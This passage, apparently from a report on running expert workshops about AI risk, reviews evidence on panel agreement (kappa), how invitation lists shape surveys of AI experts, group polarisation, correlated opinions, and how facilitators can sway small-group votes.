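The heart panels agreed about inappropriate use far more often than the hysterectomy panels did, yet the kappas are almost identical. On the heart procedure, the question with the lower agreement has the higher kappa. Both oddities come from the way kappa treats chance:

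kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the panels' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most by which it could have exceeded chance. Suppose two panels judge the same 200 invented scenarios and each calls 11 inappropriate, with six in common. They disagree on ten scenarios and agree on the other 190, or 95 per cent.

But each panel rated 94.5 per cent of scenarios "not inappropriate", so two panels that each picked 11 scenarios at random to rate "inappropriate" would also agree on most of them. Both would rate 0.945 × 0.945 = 89.3 per cent of scenarios "not inappropriate" and 0.055 × 0.055 = 0.3 per cent "inappropriate", so chance agreement is 89.6 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.950 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or 0.52. The panels flagged 16 different scenarios as inappropriate, but only six were flagged by both.

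If each panel instead said yes to a third of the scenarios, the panels would agree by chance only 56 per cent of the time, and an observed agreement of 92 per cent would give a kappa of about 0.82. This is probably why the question about necessity did so well.

The same arithmetic applies to any workshop that picks a few items from a long list. RAND and Irregular used a list of 68 projects for AI security. Two panels that each chose five of those projects at random would agree on about 86 per cent of the list. An organiser could report that figure as strong agreement between independent groups.

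Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. From panel to panel, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, in effect a doubling, and the share classed as necessary varied by 20 per cent. They concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not be used alone to decide an individual patient's care.

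These panels used the same method and scenarios, and their members came from the same country and pool of nominees, so a kappa of about 0.5 is close to the best an organiser can expect on a question like this. The American and Dutch angioplasty panels, which came from different pools, had a kappa of 0.03. The comparison is rough because that kappa is based on patients and Shekelle's on scenarios, but it suggests that the choice of pool matters much more than which of its members attend.

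Panel members may not need to meet. Washington et al. had three in-person panels and one panel working by mail rate the same two procedures. Agreement between the two methods, measured by kappa, was 0.57 for inappropriate heart procedures, 0.70 for inappropriate hysterectomies and 0.76 for necessary heart procedures, about the same as agreement between separate in-person panels. Only three of 636 hysterectomy cases were rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate by the other.

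The cataract study is less reassuring. Its mixed panel that worked by mail rated 26 per cent of the real operations as uncertain and approved only 70 per cent, while the panels that met rated 7 or 8 per cent as uncertain. The mail panel also had different members, so either the different membership or the lack of a meeting could explain the gap.

### Do groups of AI experts differ?

The largest comparison found few differences between groups of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, with 339 experts. It sorts the experts into computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and compares every pair of groups on each question relevant to the speed of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level,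 when about 20 would be expected by chance alone. The results give little support to the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are bullish.

This is good evidence that an expert's field, in this broad sense, does not determine their forecast. The evidence has limits, some of which the institute acknowledges. Each group is small, so the comparison could miss modest differences. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so the industry results are weak evidence about the people who build the most advanced systems. The questions also concerned things like electricity use, self-driving taxis and mathematics scores, and people who agree about those can still disagree about whether AI could escape human control.

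The groups look very different on that question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
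| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The invitation list can greatly change the average response to the first statement without anyone changing their mind. If all 24 of the institute's guests are academics like those in this survey, their average is 3.27, slightly on the side of "overstated". With twelve academics and twelve safety researchers it is 2.42, and with four academics and twenty safety researchers it is 1.85, a clear rejection. The guest list matters less for the third statement, since every group agrees with it on average.

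The safety researchers' figures probably come from only seven respondents, since all nine of the group's published averages are exact multiples of one-seventh. Most of the survey's safety researchers also came through one Cambridge fellowship. The direction of the gap is believable, because people who think the danger is exaggerated seldom choose to work on it, but its size is a rough guess.

Field also looked at familiarity with AI safety arguments. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) were less likely to call the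 risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be so, but worried people also read more about what worries them, and safety researchers know the vocabulary because of their jobs. In a small test of Field's explanation, survey respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. Five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if sent the right pre-reading.

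Employer may matter more than field. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked, or had worked, at a frontier AI company and nine were academics. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems that improve AI research would lead to explosive growth. With so few people, this difference is only suggestive. It fits the medical pattern, in which people rate highly what they do themselves, and here too it is unclear whether that comes from self-interest or knowledge.

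The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated AI progress. Its median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, but according to Todd, models reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The panel's four professions had agreed with one another, and all were wrong. Todd found that company leaders, unlike the other groups, had been slightly too optimistic. Inviting people from several fields can guard against a blind spot in one field, but it does not help when they all share it.

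Even if company staff judge the pace of progress better, AI workshops should not simply defer to them. Knowing how fast a technology is improving is different from knowing whether a rule would work, and the medical finding about performance criteria suggests that companies will judge the rules that bind them more harshly than others do.

### How people get onto the list

An organiser can choose a balanced pool and still end up with an unbalanced room, because most people who receive an invitation decline it.

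| Study | Invitations and response | Routes in |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, groups that met | 2,680 GPs, of whom 5.8% took part | Random sample of English GPs |
| Field | 1,090 emails, about 10% | Mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference |
| Field and colleagues | 182 people, of whom 25 (14%) took part | Published work, conference workshops, contacts and referrals |
| Saeri and colleagues | 826 tracked invitations, of whom 163 (20%) took part | Database, referrals, open form, professional networks |

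*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these, 163 came from a database or from other participants' nominations. The remaining 109 or so, about 40 per cent, must have come through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Nobody knows how many people saw the call through those routes and ignored it.

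In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts on average gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments take no further measures. The definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The entry requirements also favoured worried experts. Participants needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so a machine learning engineer who thinks the subject is overblown would seldom qualify.

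Participants also rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. If specialists exaggerate the importance of their own subject, this would inflate every estimate. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, but only twentieth in the severity ratings, which came from people who claimed to know about it. This hints that specialists don't always exaggerate, but the evidence is weak because concern and severity are different measures. Asking everyone to rate every risk, and publishing specialists' ratings beside everyone else's, would have settled the question.

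Personal networks narrow a list further, since people tend to know others who think as they do. In the study of AI researchers, 10 of the 25 interviewees came through referrals or through contacts from a training programme in AI safety. Field and colleagues tried to offset this by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which any organiser could easily do. But they also searched the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and recruited from workshops on self-improving models. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and part of that agreement came from the search terms.

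The forecasting panel handled referrals more carefully. Members recommended another 172 people, who had to qualify under another recruitment category or have enough academic citations. This rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled. The institute then reweighted the answers so that the panel matched the observable characteristics of the people it had set out to reach, and the headline results did not change. Reweighting can correct for characteristics such as profession, but not for attitudes that nobody recorded before sending the invitations.

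Organisers who take all this seriously will usually try to invite both camps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mostly over forecasts and over what causes what, while values played a larger part in the debate about relationships with AI companions. Evidence could in principle settle disputes over forecasts and causes, but Koçak and colleagues note that when other researchers brought opposing experts together for months of structured work on AI risk, the experts' views hardly converged. A two-day workshop is unlikely to produce more agreement.

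A balanced guest list can therefore keep contested proposals out of a report that depends on a consensus threshold. The 25 interviewed researchers were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them, but almost all favoured measures that make companies more transparent. If the same people had met as a workshop with a 70 per cent threshold, their report would have recommended transparency and left out red lines. A workshop of people who already support red lines would have recommended both. A policymaker who read both reports could easily think the second group had found something the first had missed.

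None of these AI studies used parallel panels, so nobody knows how often a second panel from the same pool would have reached the same conclusions. Organisers could find out without much difficulty by copying Shekelle's procedure. They would ask conference committees, company safety teams, regulators and civil society groups to nominate people, then draw two panels at random and give both the same list to rate. Two panels of twelve need no more guests than one workshop of 24, and the organisers could publish the kappa between the panels next to the recommendations.

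## What changes when experts are split into small groups and talk?

Most workshops divide their guests into small groups soon after the opening session, mainly so that more people get to speak. If the institute's 24 guests talk for an hour, each has an average of two and a half minutes to speak in a single group, or ten minutes in four groups of six. The groups then report back, and the organisers build much of the output from those reports.

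Talking gives people new information, but it also makes their opinions more alike. Psychologists and political scientists have measured both effects for decades, mostly with students and members of the public.

### Groups talk about what everyone already knows

A group of specialists should know more than any one of its members. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups use that extra knowledge. Students read descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose the best. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. The remaining facts were neutral.

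When every student read every fact, 83 per cent of the 18 groups chose A. For another 38 groups, the researchers spread the facts among the members. In one version, each student saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of its bad ones, along with all four of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. The four students together still held every fact, so if each had mentioned their two points in A's favour, everyone would have known all eight. Only 18 per cent of the 38 groups chose A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the group can see which option is best only by pooling what its members know.

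Discussion made the mistake more common. In the version biased towards B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 per cent before the meeting to 75 per cent after it, although the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different facts.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows has a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one person knows has a 30 per cent chance. In a group of twelve, the chance rises to 99 per cent for the shared fact but stays at 30 per cent for the unshared one. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. All seven groups that found A despite the scattered facts had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

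Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 experiments of this kind. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone knew everything. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. The groups discussed more shared than unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality.

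Sharing every fact would not solve the whole problem, because people judge new facts in light of the option they already prefer. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still miss the best option after sharing everything relevant.

Larson and colleagues (1996) found that even teams of medical experts discussed shared information more readily than information only one member had. But these experiments are close to a worst case, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones supported the wrong answer. Nobody knows how often that happens in a real workshop. When private and shared information support the same answer, a group that ignores the private information will usually still reach it.

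At an AI workshop, the conversation will tend to return to the pre-read, because the institute's background paper and its 15 draft measures are the only things all 24 guests are sure to have in common. Something only one guest knows, such as how a company's safety team handled an incident, may never come up. Company staff may also have signed agreements that stop them from mentioning it, which was not a problem for the students.

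Groups seem to share more information when members disagree, when they have tried to recall relevant facts before the meeting, and when they know who is expert in what, according to a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues summarised in PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*. Not every kind of disagreement helps, though. Stasser and Titus split some groups between supporters of B and supporters of C, hoping that the conflict would bring out the case for A, but these groups chose A no more often than the others. In the experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. A facilitator can ask directly for unshared information, but only if they know it exists.

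How well a group performs can also depend on whether its members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had small groups identify the suspect in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups containing people who knew each other did better when each member held unique clues. Many participants in an AI safety workshop already know each other, which probably makes them readier to speak up. But friends also tend to have read the same things, so they may have less unshared information to contribute.

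### When discussion makes people more extreme

Group polarisation is the tendency of a group to finish a discussion with a more extreme version of the view it began with. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, researchers have found it in hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After talking among themselves, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. One explanation is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side. Another is that people who want the group's approval move towards the views it seems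 to favour.

On some topics, discussion moves groups in one direction regardless of who is present. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries and found that juries systematically awarded higher damages than the median amount their members had favoured beforehand. They attribute this to a rhetorical asymmetry in which arguing for a higher award is easier than arguing for a lower one. A group discussing an AI catastrophe may have a similar asymmetry, since someone who argues for a lower risk rating can easily sound complacent. This is speculation, but organisers could check it by collecting private ratings before and after the discussion.

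The main evidence against polarisation as a general law comes from Deliberative Polls, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers invite a random sample of the public, assign people to groups at random, send everyone balanced briefing material and let them question a panel of experts. The groups do not have to agree, and participants give their views in anonymous questionnaires. In 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups, a group's average view on an issue became more extreme only 45 per cent of the time. The typical shift was 0.022 towards the middle on a scale from 0 to 1. Individuals moved by about 0.2 on the same scale, so they had not simply ignored the discussion. The groups also did not drift towards the views of their richer or better-educated members, a common worry about open discussion.

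Random assignment produces mixed groups, so the polls might only show that mixing prevents polarisation. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, tested like-minded groups. They gave each of 216 people, mostly students, ten points worth five euros, and asked how many they would keep and how many they would give to a local refugee organisation. Everyone decided alone, then discussed and voted in an anonymous chat group of three, then decided alone again.

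| Group | Points kept alone | Points kept in the group vote | Points kept alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, selfish | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Like-minded, generous | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

The like-minded groups moved towards an even split, although the change among the generous groups was small enough to be chance. When people decided alone again, they went back to roughly where they had started, so the discussion had changed how they were willing to vote in a group but persuaded hardly anyone. Jachimowicz and Puppe think a fairness norm is responsible for the shift, because appeals to fairness were the most common argument in the chats. The test was also a little lopsided, since people who already keep nine points out of ten have little room to become more selfish.

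The studies differ in several conditions at once. The Colorado groups shared a political outlook and heard mainly from each other. The polls mixed people, supplied balanced information and did not ask for a verdict. The groups dividing money were like-minded, but they had an obvious fair answer in the even split and did not know that the researchers had sorted them. No experiment has varied all of these conditions separately, so the safest reading is that like-mindedness makes polarisation possible and the surrounding conditions determine whether it happens. Nobody knows what a fair probability of AI catastrophe would be, so a like-minded group in an AI workshop has no equivalent of the even split and less to keep it from polarising.

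How opinions are spread within a group also matters. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked thousands of people at live events to rate the acceptability of controversial actions from 0 to 10, then try to agree on a rating in groups of three. The average view became more extreme in 41.1 per cent of the debates and less extreme in 42.5 per cent. The member with the middle opinion had the most influence, especially if confident. If a group's ratings are 0, 9 and 10, for example, the average is 6.3 but the middle rating is 9, so the group becomes more extreme if it follows its middle member.

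The same thing could happen to a table of six AI experts with one sceptic. The sceptic would lower the average of the private ratings but have little effect on the view the group agrees on. Organisers who report only that view would therefore lose most of the evidence that a sceptic was there.

A group's average opinion may not show all the effects of discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. Some members may move one way and some the other, leaving the average unchanged.

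### Counting opinions that are not independent

Suppose 20 experts each estimate the year in which some AI milestone will arrive. If their errors are independent, the estimates that are too early tend to cancel those that are too late, so the average is much more accurate than a typical individual estimate. If the experts have been listening to each other, they tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors cancel less.

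A correlation, r, measures how far two people's errors go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Assume that everyone's random error is about the same size and that r is the same for every pair. The average of n opinions is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance, the average squared size of the random error. If a single expert's estimate has variance V, the average of n independent estimates has variance V ÷ n. When each pair of errors has correlation r, each error overlaps with the n − 1 others, which raises the variance of the average to V × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. Dividing V by this variance gives the effective number.

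With r = 0.3, a single group of 20 experts counts as only about three independent people. Adding more experts to that group barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 3.3. Splitting the 20 into four separate groups of five gives a much higher effective number.

| Arrangement of 20 experts | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| No contact, independent errors | 20 ÷ 1 | 20 |
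| One group, r = 0.3 | 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) | 3.0 |
| Four separate groups, r = 0.3 inside each | 4 × 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) | 9.1 |
| The same four groups, with r = 0.1 between groups | 20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.1) | 5.4 |

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a real workshop's correlation is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. The last row is probably the most realistic, because experts who work in the same field and have read the same background paper arrive with correlated errors. The gain from separate groups also shrinks if the groups report back before everyone votes, since each person has then heard from all four groups. To keep the benefit, an organiser has to collect the ratings before the groups meet again.

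The formula covers only random error, not a bias that everyone shares. Suppose each expert's random error is typically ten years, and all 20 also place the milestone six years too late because they underestimate how fast the field is moving. The average forecast is then typically off by about 8.3 years with one group of 20 and about 6.9 with four separate groups. Even with unlimited independent experts, it would still be off by 6. Grouping the Forecasting Research Institute's experts differently would not have corrected the error they shared about AI's progress in mathematics.

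### Why a few small groups can beat a crowd

When people talk, they can correct each other's mistakes, which reduces their errors. But the drawbacks of talking described so far suggest that organisers should keep experts apart and average their private estimates. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

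Researchers asked 5,180 people at a live event to answer eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of only four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. People's averaged answers improved by less than 3 per cent on the questions they had not discussed, so a second chance to think does not explain the difference. The groups' agreed answers were also less biased than the average of their members' first guesses, so discussion reduced some of the error that averaging does not remove.

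Opinions became more alike within each group, but the groups moved further apart, so it mattered whose answers the researchers averaged. When they averaged second answers from people who had each sat in a different group, the error was 26 per cent lower than when they averaged the same number of people from whole groups. The effective number predicts this pattern.

Estimates from one or two groups were no better than the average of their members' first guesses. The advantage appeared only when the answers of three or more groups were averaged. Workshops usually give each small group a different topic, which leaves one group's answer per topic and nothing to average. If the institute wants better estimates, all four tables should answer the same question separately.

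How the groups talk also matters. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment with 125 groups of four in online chatrooms and obtained the same basic result. The transcripts showed that some groups combined their members' first guesses, while others broke the question into parts, for instance by estimating the Eiffel Tower's height as 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each, or 350 metres. Breaking the question into parts was associated with smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20).

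The researchers then randomly assigned 60 new groups to one approach or the other, and the groups that broke the problem into parts were more accurate. In a further study, breaking the problem into parts worked better for groups than for individuals working alone.

An AI workshop could use this method for some of its questions. A group can work out how many inspectors a licensing scheme needs by estimating how many models would need a licence each year and how many weeks each inspection would take. The chance that an AI system escapes human control also breaks down into parts, but people have no everyday experience to help them estimate each part. All the questions in these experiments had correct answers that someone could look up. When participants disagree about values, such as how much innovation to give up for safety, the average of several groups' answers is a compromise, and it is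 no more accurate than any other compromise.

### Who should sit together

Workshop organisers usually either mix specialties within small groups or give each specialty its own table. More rarely, they group people by what they already think. Each arrangement suits a different purpose.

Members of a mixed group know different things, so the group can gain the most from pooling information and lose the most if it discusses only what everyone already knows. Organisers can help by giving each guest a few minutes to write down what they know that others may not, and by introducing people by their expertise as well as their job title. Mixed groups also suit workshops where several tables answer the same question. If the organisers assign people at random, or at random within each profession, any difference between the tables' answers shows how much the result depends on who was in the conversation.

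Mixed groups do not always reach better answers, though. In Raine's experiment with English clinicians, groups made up only of GPs matched the research evidence more often than mixed groups did. Mixed groups can also agree because they lack information. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs used a computer simulation to show that people with conflicting interests can reach a consensus on limited information when full information would have left them deeply divided. For example, a start-up founder and a consumer advocate may both support licensing until they learn who would pay for it.

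Groups of specialists from a single field suit technical work that outsiders would slow down, such as deciding which tests could detect a dangerous capability. Their members share a vocabulary and can check each other's reasoning. But their errors are also likely to be more closely correlated, and because each table covers only its own field, participants have to combine their knowledge in the plenary, where they have the least time. Specialists are also likely to rate their own kind of solution highly, as they do on medical panels.

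Grouping experts by their prior views is the riskiest arrangement when the aim is to produce an estimate, because like-minded groups tend to polarise. It can still help organisers find out what a disagreement is about. Sceptics of AI risk who sit together can develop their best arguments without having to defend the basics, and four people in a minority are more likely to be heard if they share a table than if they are spread across four. Organisers should then compare the two groups' results rather than average them. They also need private ratings from before the meeting, both to sort the experts and to see how far each group moved.

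### Letting a small group write the draft

Some medical panels have small groups draft recommendations as well as discuss the evidence. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which publishes guidelines on cancer care, introduced a panel subgroup method in 2017, partly because its panels had grown and its volunteers were losing interest. *The Panel Subgroup (PSG) Method* (Ismaila, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The organisers divide a panel by expertise into working groups of three to six people. Each group meets every two to four weeks with a methodologist, a specialist in assessing evidence. It reviews the studies on its questions, drafts recommendations and writes its part of the guideline. It then presents the drafts to the full panel, which discusses and finalises them.

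Ismaila and colleagues compared nine guidelines that ASCO produced using subgroups with seven produced through full panel meetings. The subgroup guidelines took 13 months on average and the full-panel guidelines took 23, although the subgroup panels had slightly more questions to answer and more studies to review. Two of the full-panel guidelines took 32 and 33 months, which raises that group's average, and the difference between the medians is smaller, at 14 and 19 months.

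ASCO let each methodologist decide whether to use the method rather than assigning it at random. Those interviewed said it is hard to use when panel members resist, so they may have chosen it for the more cooperative panels. ASCO's own guideline department also conducted the evaluation. Still, the speed-up is plausible because several groups can work at once. The methodologists also reported that quieter members participated more, but that the writing was uneven, a few sought-after experts faced heavy demands, and the full panel sometimes had to redo work because a subgroup lacked the right expertise.

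Ismaila and colleagues measured speed and did not ask whether the recommendations would have been different if the full panel had drafted them. Some may have been, because the subgroup has read the evidence closely while the rest of the panel knows mainly what the subgroup presents. A study that the subgroup left out becomes unshared information that nobody else can bring up. One methodologist said that with this method "Consensus is reached quicker", which could mean that the drafts were good or that the others had little basis for objecting.

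If five members of a 17-person guideline panel draft a recommendation and the other twelve go along with it, it rests mostly on the judgement of those five, though it looks like the judgement of all 17. At a correlation of 0.3, those five would count as about 2.3 independent opinions. Small groups at AI workshops are in a weaker position, since they often have an hour or two, no systematic review and no methodologist. If a recommendation is likely to be influential, the organisers could ask two subgroups to draft it separately and show both drafts to the full group. This would double the work on that recommendation, but differences between the drafts would show the other participants which points were open to dispute.

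## How far can a facilitator move a group?

A facilitator can steer the process of a discussion by deciding who speaks, for how long and when to move on. They can also steer its content by offering a view, supplying a fact, rephrasing what somebody said or summing up. Organisers usually introduce facilitators as neutral, which implies that they will manage only the process.

It is hard to run a discussion without steering its content. A facilitator who says "So we agree that licensing comes first, let's move on" keeps the session on schedule but also tells the participants what they think. Someone who plays a minister in a simulated crisis steers the content as part of the job.

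### A vote on coursework

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested content steering on 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale. The students decided two questions about their coursework by majority vote, and the results bound the whole class. They could write either three short papers or one short paper and one long one. They could take either one final covering the whole course or a midterm and a final that each covered part of it.

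The researchers divided the students at random into 24 groups of four to six. Each student privately recorded their preferences. Each group then discussed the writing question for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, and did the same for the exam question. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

A graduate student moderated each group, using a script the researchers had picked at random for that discussion. Neutral moderators expressed no opinion. The others gave one argument for their assigned option at the start, one halfway through and one just before the vote, and could nod or shake their heads while students talked. The arguments were mild and used only information the students already had. For example, some moderators offered the "little tip" that three short papers might take less time than one eight-page paper, while others, arguing for the long paper, pointed out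 that three papers need three ideas.

| Question | Moderator's script | Students | Voted for the popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Neutral | 41 | 83% |
| Writing | For the popular option (three short papers) | 34 | 97% |
| Writing | For the unpopular option | 32 | 62.5% |
| Exams | Neutral | 49 | 94% |
| Exams | For the popular option (midterm and final) | 31 | 97% |
| Exams | For the unpopular option | 27 | 74% |

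On the writing question, moderators raised the vote for the option they backed by 14 percentage points when it was the popular one and by 20.5 points when it was the unpopular one. On the exam question, moderators who backed the unpopular option reduced the popular option's vote by 19.8 points. About 12 of those points went to the unpopular option, and the other 7 were students who declared themselves indifferent.

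The large majorities limited what the experiment could measure. With a neutral moderator, 83 per cent of students already chose three short papers, so a moderator who backed that option could add at most 17 points. On the exam question a moderator could add at most 6 points to the majority, and the small gain could easily be chance. Moderators may have been just as persuasive when they backed the popular option, but the experiment could not have detected it. The shifts towards the unpopular options are a better guide to moderators' influence because there was plenty of room for votes to move. Even so, most of the class agreed to begin with, so the results don't show how far a moderator could move an evenly split group, where a shift of 20 points would decide the result.

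The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20.5-point shift runs from just above zero to 41 points. Twelve of those 32 students voted for the unpopular option, compared with the five or six expected at the neutral groups' rate, so the result depends on about six people.

The interval should probably be wider still, because the calculation treats every student as independent. Spada and Vreeland argue that they need no correction because students were assigned to groups at random, but the students in each group then talked to each other and heard the same moderator. If votes within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the 32 students would count as about 16 independent ones, and the interval would include zero. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the estimate rises to 57 points when the researchers add controls for group composition and student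 characteristics. The direction is more believable than the size, since the same pattern appeared on both questions.

If a facilitator shifted support among the institute's 24 guests by 20 percentage points, about five of them would change their vote. A measure with 13 supporters would then have 18 and pass a 70 per cent threshold.

Spada and Vreeland could not separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from the effect of the argument that came with it. Their moderators also complained that the script paralysed them and limited their influence. A facilitator who can choose when to intervene, answer objections and sum up in their own words might move a group further.

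### Moderators with opinions of their own

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied moderators who had their own preferences, whereas the Yale moderators read out preferences that the researchers had given them. The moderators led groups in a national deliberation on economic priorities in the African island state of São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers drew them at random from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and randomly assigned some of them to more than one group. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' outcomes, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own preferences.

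This is closer to an expert workshop than the Yale experiment was, because the moderators were prominent people with views on the subject. But the share of variation is a rough measure, because when each moderator leads only one or a few groups, some of the variation will match the moderators by chance. The movement towards the moderators' preferences is better evidence, but the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the event, so the groups might have influenced the moderators. Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely, since the same people would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

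By contrast, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators influenced participants' opinions at a similar event in Tanzania. They invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss what the country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. Participants changed their opinions on several points, and support for independent oversight of the revenue grew.

The choice of moderators may explain the difference. James Fishkin worked on the Tanzanian study, and moderators in his Deliberative Polls are instructed to be neutral and not to force a consensus. In São Tomé, the moderators came from public life. The two events also differed in country, topic and format, so this is only a plausible guess.

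Facilitators who are given neutral instructions may still have preferences. Spada and Vreeland point out that professional moderators often train in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time, so they may favour agreement without meaning to. They suggest this as one reason why Deliberative Polls seldom polarise while laboratory groups without moderators often do. A facilitator could steer a workshop on AI risk towards agreement in the same way, and its report would then overstate how much the participants agreed.

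Not all facilitators are neutral. In 2009 Spada attended weekly meetings about the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout and warn that critics of the city government would not receive money for their projects. A facilitator at an AI workshop is unlikely to go that far, but may work for the foundation that funds half the guests, and people can notice this without being told.

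### Managing turns

Steering the process can also change the result. In the Yale experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some groups a strict discussion rule. No one could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak, and the moderator cut off long speeches. On the writing question, this rule raised the vote for the unpopular option by 17 points, whether or not the moderator was neutral. The moderators' arguments for that option raised it by about 20 points. On the exam question, the rule lowered the vote for the popular option by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

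This is probably because supporters of the unpopular option would otherwise have kept quiet. Most people would call the rule fair, and it may well produce better decisions, since it also gives each person a chance to mention something that only they know. But it still affects the result. So does letting people speak whenever they like, because that favours whoever is most confident.

Other experiments on process steering give mixed results. According to Spada and Vreeland, Fulwider (2005) randomly assigned groups to talk with or without a moderator and found that opinions were more likely to change in the moderated groups. Farrar and colleagues (2009) compared active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed views, and found no robust difference in participants' opinions afterwards.

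Pierce, Neeley and Budziak (2007) found in *Can Deliberative Democracy Work in Hierarchical Organizations?* that trained moderators reduce the advantage of people whom others see as authorities, even inside a hierarchical organisation. That would help a junior researcher who shares a table with a famous professor. According to Spada and Vreeland, the study also found that participants considered the procedure fairer when moderators kept their views to themselves.

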